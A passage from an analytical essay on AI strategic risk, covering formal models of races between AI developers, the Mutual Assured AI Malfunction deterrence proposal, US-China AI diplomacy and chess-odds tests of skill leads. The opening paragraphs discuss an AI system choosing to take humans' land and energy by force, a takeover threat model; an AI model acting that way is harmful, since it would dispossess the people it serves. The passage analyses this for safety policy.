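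The theory of comparative advantage, which economists usually offer as reassurance, doesn't help much here. It shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it assumes that each party keeps what it owns. It doesn't imply that an AI system would earn more by trading with humans than by taking their land and energy for its own use. The more productive the system becomes, the more it could do with those resources.

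Humans could avoid war by accepting a smaller share as the AI system grows stronger. If we ignore trade, a system with a 95% chance of victory would accept a share of no less than 0.85. But humans who foresee this have the same reason to act early as B had in the preventive war example, and the AI system can work that out too. Legal rights would prevent such a war only if something still enforced them after the balance of power had shifted.

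Other AI systems may be the best enforcers. If many of them own property under the same laws as humans, one that seized human property would give the rest a reason to fear for their own, and they might unite to stop it. Letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, as Goldstein suggests, could strengthen their interest in those laws. This can work only if no single system is strong enough to defeat all the others combined, and if the others don't find it easier to agree on new laws that protect only AI systems.

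## Models of races between developers

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft, the follower's delay and the time it needs to prepare are fixed. Real developers can also gain time by testing less, and there are several formal models of how much safety they would give up to win. In these models, a bigger lead generally makes the leader more careful but can make the laggard more reckless. Which effect is larger depends a lot on whether the laggard can win from behind.

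### A lead as room for caution

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which here means only its ability to build AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

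A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, which would give the second team a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake if

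*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) derive it separately, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as a special case of a more general model. They find that when Δ/*e* is below 1, the second team's safety is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which makes the two scores equal. The leader wins this tie, but would lose if it were any safer.

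With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff if the leader wins | Second team's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | cannot overtake |

When the enmity between teams, *e*, is 1, the second team would give up all its safety to stop the leader, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. When *e* is 0.5, the second team is less willing to risk a disaster, and the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead. If the lead shrinks to zero, the leader's safety does too, whatever the level of enmity.

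Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it measures the loss from coming second relative to the loss from a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −*C*. Rescaling these payoffs to fit the model gives *e* = 1/(1 + *C*). A leader ahead by 0.2 is then completely safe if *C* is at least 4. So in this model, teams are more careful when a disaster would be worse.

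### More teams and better information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the capability gap between the top two. If each of *n* teams has a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to µ, that gap averages µ/(*n* + 1), which is µ/3 for two teams and µ/6 for five. When µ is high, differences in capability affect the result more than cutting safety does.

The effect of information is less obvious. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

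Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| Teams | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities are already completely safe. If they learn each other's capabilities, there is a one in four chance that the gap is more than 1, in which case the leader stays completely safe. Otherwise the leader has to cut its safety to match the gap. Information can only do harm in this case, because the teams can't become any safer than they already are.

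Armstrong and colleagues find exceptions to both results. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams makes a disaster less likely. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The harm from public information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery and colleagues add luck, so a team with a lower score can win. In one of their examples, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins more than about 65% of the time. In a less predictable race, a team that learns it is far ahead or far behind stops cutting corners, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. In their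 model, knowing nothing is still never more dangerous than having information, but a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own progress.

### A laggard that can win from behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the second team never wins, and it affects the result only because it could overtake a leader that was too careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the laggard a real chance of winning. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and each chooses in every period whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster. A state that knows more can deploy the same version at a lower risk, and at the highest level of knowledge there is no risk.

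A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects the laggard. Suppose the leader will win soon unless the laggard deploys now. Deploying gives the laggard a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. For the laggard, winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. If the laggard waits, it gets −*e*. If it deploys, it gets −0.2 − 0.5*e* on average, which is better if *e* is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 10% and the risk of disaster is unchanged, *e* must be above two thirds for deploying to be better.

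A hostile laggard with a fair chance of winning takes the gamble, while a weak or less hostile one doesn't. If the hostile laggard caught up, it might be able to deploy the same version with a 5% risk of disaster, so closing the gap would make the race safer. But closing the gap makes the race more dangerous if the laggard was previously too weak or not hostile enough to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore doesn't support a general rule that either close races or unequal ones are safer.

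Stafford and colleagues say their results depend crucially on how they assume the race ends. In their model, a state's chance of winning with a given version of the technology doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is in knowledge. They expect quite different results if the race ends when one side falls too far behind and gives up. The most dangerous time would then probably be just before the laggard gives up. Neither assumption seems right for every technology. A laggard might win with a crude cyberweapon that happens to work, but it is less likely to beat a much better AI researcher at research.

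In their model, making a technology safer can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, neither side deploys its most powerful version when the risk of disaster from each attempt is above about 20%. Between 17% and 20%, both sides deploy it if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, they deploy it at every stage. A small safety improvement that lowers the risk past one of these thresholds can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

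A leader might instead share other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this pact in *The IAEA Solution*. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is of intermediate size.

### When pausing serves each side

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two rival states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Their preprint has four variables:

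- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each side, compared with the value of a safe win.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead affects who wins.

The model assumes that a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and that a state that pauses has no chance of causing one. Racing while the rival pauses is equivalent to having an extra 0.15 of capability. If *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

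The formulas in the preprint's appendix give the lowest value of *C* at which each side would pause:

| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Either side, no gap** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Frontrunner, 0.2 ahead** | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Laggard, 0.2 behind** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The frontrunner is easy to persuade to pause. If the laggard pauses, racing would raise the frontrunner's chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, with a 15% risk that its victory would end in catastrophe. The laggard has more to gain from racing because it will probably lose otherwise, and it can cause a catastrophe only if it wins.

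Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds", and the table shows where each begins. With no gap, both sides race if *C* is below 1.6 (Preemption). If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each side pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise (Trust). Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever it expects the other to do (Safe Harmony).

With a gap of 0.2, both sides race if *C* is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which is called Subversion. Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both sides to pause. The laggard would still race if the frontrunner did, but it knows the frontrunner will pause.

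The same capability gap can therefore make a pause more or less likely. If *C* is 3, equally capable developers could agree to pause, but a developer 0.2 behind its rival would race. If *C* is 5, a pair with that gap would both pause, while equally capable developers might still race out of mistrust. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier. With no gap, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for joining a rival's pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, because racing then does less to improve a developer's chances.

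In this model, however, one side still builds superintelligence if both pause. It does so safely, and the frontrunner is still the favourite to get there first, which is a large part of why the frontrunner finds pausing so attractive. A real moratorium might instead keep both sides from building superintelligence, or give the laggard time to catch up. A frontrunner that expected either result would be harder to persuade to pause than the table suggests.

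Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly recognise the danger, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of government AI safety institutes. The model's result depends on whether a government thinks losing control would be two, four or ten times as bad as winning would be good, and this evidence of concern doesn't measure that. How developers have behaved when they had a lead, or a reason to pause, is an empirical question.

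### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that once a race is under way, a worse potential disaster does not slow it. Tan models the moment of deployment. A successful AI is worth *V* to the side that deploys it first, and deployment costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise each side suffers a disaster of size *D*.

If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

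- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a side compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, whatever the value of *D*.

Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. Each side would rather deploy than let its rival do so if *V* is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If *V* is 40, for example, a side expects −18 if it deploys first and −40 if its rival does. If *D* rises to 2,000, the upper threshold rises to 512.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without making either side wait.

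Tan contrasts a race between AI developers with nuclear deterrence, in which a side that holds back can expect to survive as long as the other side holds back too. In the AI race, holding back gives no protection, because the rival's AI could cause the same disaster.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the rival will deploy if you don't, so the model has no payoff for both sides waiting. If both could wait and get 0, a side that trusted its rival to wait would prefer that to the −18 it expects from deploying, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way, unlike the RAND games, in which both sides can still choose whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race,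 but they find that certainty implausible and add that a state's own choices affect whether its rivals race.

The other assumption is that the risk of disaster is the same whichever side deploys. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team can overtake the leader only by being less safe, so overtaking makes a disaster more likely. If, in Tan's example, getting ahead of the rival means cutting π from 0.8 to 0.7, a side prefers to deploy first only if *V* is above about 43, or above 300 if *D* is 2,000. *D* no longer cancels out, so a worse disaster makes each side more willing to wait.

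The opposite happens if each side believes its own AI would be safer. Suppose each thinks its own has a π of 0.8 and its rival's only 0.7. With *D* at 200, each would rather deploy first, even if the AI were worth nothing, to stop the other from doing so. The greater the disaster they fear, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan calls it the "saviour premium" and sees it in AI company leaders who say they must be at the frontier because their rivals would be less careful. I find this part of the argument more convincing than the exact cancellation because it needs only a difference in beliefs.

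Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is for a regulator to require a deposit from developers, which they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. To make a developer as cautious as someone who cared about both sides, the penalty would have to be 2*D*, which nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. Tan suggests that a smaller deposit would still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive. The second is to share the prize. In the example with *D* at 200, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would have the same effect as the full penalty. But someone would have to enforce that guarantee against a winner who, by assumption, can dominate everyone else.

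### A single winner, a known gap and a lasting prize

In all these models the race ends when one side wins, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system, which could also be dangerous. Emery and colleagues consider a related case, in which the overall risk depends partly on the loser's safety. This makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to have been less careful and because each side relies on the other's precautions. For example, when neither side knows any capabilities and enmity is 1, giving the loser's safety as much weight as the winner's halves the safety both sides choose, unless they would otherwise have been completely safe. A lead that makes the winner careful is therefore less reassuring if the loser's system is still running after the race.

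The formula Δ/*e* also requires both teams to know the gap. A leader that thinks it is 0.4 ahead when it is 0.2 ahead may choose too much safety and lose to a less careful rival. If it can't measure its lead, it may prefer to act as if the lead were small. Inspections would help a leader that is far ahead because, as Tan points out, it could stop worrying for a while about being overtaken. But the laggard would also learn when the leader was about to deploy, and Tan expects that this could provoke the laggard into deploying an unsafe system first.

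The assumption that safety slows developers down is surely right for some precautions, such as delaying a release for more tests. Other safety work makes a product more useful, because customers want systems that do what they ask. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the ability to check an AI system's work is becoming one of the most defensible advantages a company can have. But they also expect companies to deploy unchecked systems, because the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

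If each unit of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model lowers a developer's score by only half a unit, a lead of 0.2 allows twice as much safety as before. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Safety methods that lower the score less could therefore do as much good as a bigger lead, at least for a leader that already wants to be careful. Stafford and colleagues' example suggests that such methods could also lead both sides to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone.

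Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AI that matches human experts at every cognitive task could dominate the others. If it couldn't, the losers might catch up, and coming second would be less frightening. Less fear of coming second lowers *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and halving *e* can double the leader's safety. But Stafford and colleagues expect a state that is about to lose its advantage to take greater risks while it still can, and a threat of sabotage could give a leader the same reason to rush.

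## Deterrence between states that build AI

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace between rival AI powers relies on the threat of sabotage, though that threat may also make a leader rush. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state losing the race can still break the leader's machines, and that fear of this could stop anyone from trying to win outright. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

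### The threat of sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, which here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to act before the system is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to climb a ladder of responses:

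1. Spying on the project.
2. Secretly degrading it, for instance by having insiders or hackers tamper with a training run.
3. Openly attacking its cooling systems or power supply through computer networks.
4. Bombing its data centres.
5. Widening the conflict, or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat makes peace more stable only if each side can see the other's projects, recognise a bid for dominance and predict how the other would respond to one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and eventually inspect each other's data centres. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Above all, the projects have to stay vulnerable, because a state that could protect its own project would have little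 reason to hold back.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This could turn a short lead into a much longer one. If AI did ten years' worth of research in one year, a rival six months behind would lag by five years of ordinary progress.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three premises: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, China would use sabotage to prevent this, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If all three hold, the United States won't develop superintelligence alone. Someone could accept this prediction but reject the further claim that such a standoff is the safest path and that people should try to bring it about.

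### Five objections

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the main criticisms that September, without Schmidt or Wang.

One criticism, which Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but those counts miss improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts, and it is spread across many laboratories, which makes it harder to track. A state that catches a foreign spy in its laboratory also can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor the work or to steal it.

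Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one project in twenty is really a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it flags 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. The state may still attack after an alarm. If sabotage always works, doing so makes sense whenever domination would be more than about three times as bad as the consequences of an attack.

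Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a policy that treats sabotage as a normal response also makes it easier to act on a false alarm, so MAIM has to improve intelligence about rivals enough to compensate. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also worries about miscalculation while nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, but argues that faster development could make relations more stable. Getting through the uncertain period quickly would reduce the risk of miscalculation, but it could also produce the sudden shift in power that, in Fearon's model, gives the weaker side a reason to attack.

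A related criticism is that MAIM has no clear red lines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a reasonably clear line, and that vague threats can work too. For example, American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

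That example is also a problem for MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect a data centre and the power plant next to it. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage wouldn't be credible.

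A clear red line is also of little use if a state can cross it and reach superintelligence before anyone can react. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would allow states to agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. But states would need to have those inspections in place before they knew whether the projections were right.

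Sabotage may also merely delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state that stops voluntarily loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, its AI programme. So it might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

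Suppose stopping is worth 0 to a state, success is worth 10, and sabotage would lose it 1 in wasted investment. Racing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 10/11, or about 91%. If sabotage led to wider losses and the state lost 10, a chance above 50% would deter it. Deterrence therefore comes largely from the upper steps of the ladder, which are also the hardest to threaten credibly.

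Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it pressed on, other states would at least learn its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Those years might be very valuable. But under this version of MAIM, states might attack each other's data centres repeatedly, whereas nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons.

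A state could also try to escape sabotage by hardening its data centres, spreading its training over many sites or hiding it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the effort would slow the state down in the race. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that anyone could harden a leading project quickly, but they matter less to a state that started years earlier or can train a model with much less hardware.

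The most worrying objection is that a state may gain by striking first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Rehman and colleagues expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say these pressures already exist. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer all-out war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja think an agreed escalation ladder that starts with small steps would make a sudden attack less likely.

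Escalating step by step takes time, though. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone stops it could then block any attack. Suppose each step takes a month to try and the rival will be out of reach in three months. A state that believes only bombing, the fourth step, would work can't start with spying, because it would get to bombing too late. A state can escalate gradually only if it thinks it has time, and a recursion would make states doubt that they do.

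### What a second strike does

In nuclear strategy, a second-strike force is one that could survive an attack and still devastate the attacker. Missile submarines are the usual example. A state with such a force can safely wait after a doubtful warning, because it doesn't have to launch its weapons to avoid losing them.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the resulting standoff as a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. If both sides can safely retaliate but neither can safely attack, each does best to hold back when it expects the other to do the same. The crisis game near the beginning of this account has this form, in which each side gets 4 if both wait, 3 if it strikes alone, 2 if both strike and 0 if only the other strikes. If a new weapon that could destroy the other side's forces raised the payoff for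 striking alone to 5, striking would be better whatever the other side did, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

MAIM lacks a second strike in this sense. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find none of them clearly present in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja consider part of this comparison unfair, because MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. The main differences are:

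| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What provokes a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What has to survive** | Enough weapons to retaliate | Neither side's project, if it becomes a threat |
| **Whether the target must know who attacked** | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, because the risk of sabotage deters by itself |
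| **Danger if nobody attacks** | Accidents and false warnings | Loss of control over the AI |

Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. Under MAIM, each side can sabotage the other's project, and has to do so before the other gets too far ahead. The ability to sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for a second strike, because it is most reliable while the leader is still weak and may disappear by the time the laggard needs it.

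When a lead in AI is itself a weapon, a state that falls behind needs a deterrent that would still work. Its existing nuclear forces are the obvious candidate. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably protect these forces well enough for them to survive a first strike guided by AI. If they are right, superintelligence would not bring total dominance, and states would have less reason to sabotage its development. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether.

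A rival could also steal the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney believe China could probably do this given current security, and a commenter who defends MAIM counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft is less violent than bombing and leaves both sides with a working system. But more copies of a dangerous model mean more chances to lose control of one, and a sufficiently advanced leader might be able to keep thieves out.

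Mazarr would rely on resilience. His "Resilient Equilibrium" combines promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a large effort to protect infrastructure and society. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their plan does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

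Mazarr contradicts MAIM on whether states should harden their data centres. He thinks hardening removes the temptation to strike first, while Hendrycks and colleagues think it protects a bid for dominance. Both can be right, depending on what the AI inside can do. Protecting an AI that can only defend the country makes waiting safer, but protecting one that could disarm a rival takes away the rival's last chance to act. Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of AI a data centre held, and a new model could change that overnight.

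Mazarr's plan works best if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly. He expects it to, because discoveries need testing and factories take time to build. He concedes that the situation could change if a single threshold appeared that made one side fear defeat.

### From mutual sabotage to mutual restraint

Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the AI race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation gives the two countries the fastest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice for both. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Only a final addition, a growing risk of disaster that both countries share, could make them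 willing to cooperate.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used throughout, which aren't Root's, show how such additions can work. Holding back counts as cooperating and sabotage as defecting. Each side gets 3 if both hold back, and a side that sabotages alone gets 5. A wonder weapon might raise that 5 to 11. In a single round, this doesn't change either side's best choice, because sabotage was already better.

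Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. If each side plays the "grim" strategy, which never forgives a defection, cooperation can last when the chance of another round is always at least 50% with the original payoffs, or at least 80% with the wonder weapon. As AGI gets closer, the chance of another round falls, and threats to retaliate later become less effective. A pre-emptive strike that disables the victim undermines cooperation even more, because the victim can no longer retaliate.

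To add the shared risk, suppose both sides lose *r* on average if either of them sabotages and races ahead. With the original payoffs, breaking the peace is now worth 5 − *r*. If *r* is above 2, this is less than the 3 from keeping the peace, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above 1/(*r* − 1), which is one half if *r* is 3 and one quarter if *r* is 5.

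Martin and Kelly go further than Root in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, November 2026), arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In this example, this would be true if *r* were above 2 and each state trusted the other enough.

A stronger version of the claim would hold even without trust. If a second racer added as much risk as the first, each would lose 2*r* when both raced, and holding back would be better whatever the other side did if *r* were above 2. But if one reckless project is enough to cause disaster, a second adds little risk, and a state that expects its rival to race has less reason to stay out. Tan's suicide region assumes the extreme case in which the rival is certain to deploy. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to AGI* likewise makes the outcome depend on how states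 weigh the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, which are harder to estimate than the mathematics is to work out.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines how rival states might come to trust each other. In its model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying, so domestic measures such as registers of computing hardware and audits of data centres can make an international agreement possible.

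In RAND's model, fear of a shared disaster deters some cheating, but only the prospect of detection and punishment deters a state from cheating to reach AGI first. That prospect weakens as AGI gets closer because less time remains for punishment. RAND therefore recommends arrangements that would make a state's position after AGI depend on how it behaved before. It also suggests that a state might help its rival pay for oversight, because the side that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible.

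### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with the help of an AI model, would add quarterly meetings about dangers that neither country can handle alone, such as engineered pathogens and AI incidents.

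Before President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, an agreement to slow down AI development looked unlikely. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders could still help by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

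The United States announced that the summit had produced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). These are modest steps, and neither is a commitment to slow down. In mid-October, the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, and China's foreign ministry objected.

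The capability gap makes a larger agreement difficult. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accepts limits that bind both countries but warns that "arms control" could become a way to preserve the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a deal that limits both countries. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also confirm the suspicion that the United States wants to preserve its lead.

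An incident channel requires less of both countries. In the earlier example, two alarms in three were false. If explanations from the other side cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, more than four alarms in five would be real, and the number of harmless projects at risk of attack would fall from 95 to about 10. But a state making a real bid for dominance would also call to say that nothing was wrong, so the explanations would need to include evidence that the country receiving them could check.

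## Tests with superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess can be used to measure how many pieces a lead in skill will offset, by having the stronger player start without some of them. Nobody can make a similar measurement of how many missiles or factories a lead in AI would offset. The best chess programs have been too strong for any human for more than twenty years, so these games can test a large lead in skill. In research on Go, however, players too weak to beat an amateur regularly beat a program that is far stronger than any professional.

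### Ratings and odds

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which predict results. Count a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should then average

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, which is 0.76 for a lead of 200 and 0.91 for a lead of 400. A performance rating uses the same formula in reverse. It is the rating that would have predicted the score a player actually made.

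A chess master has a rating of about 2200, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, about 2850. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts the program Stockfish 14 at about 3550.

A player who starts without a piece gives "odds" of that piece. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Extra resources help most when their owner has the skill to keep and use them, so a piece's value in Elo points depends on the player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a club player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway.

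### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The strictest test of rook odds took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, using a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero adapted to play without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* is the operators' own account of the match. The human players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and prize money gave them a reason to try. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

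In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so its performance rating was 2321, a little above master level.

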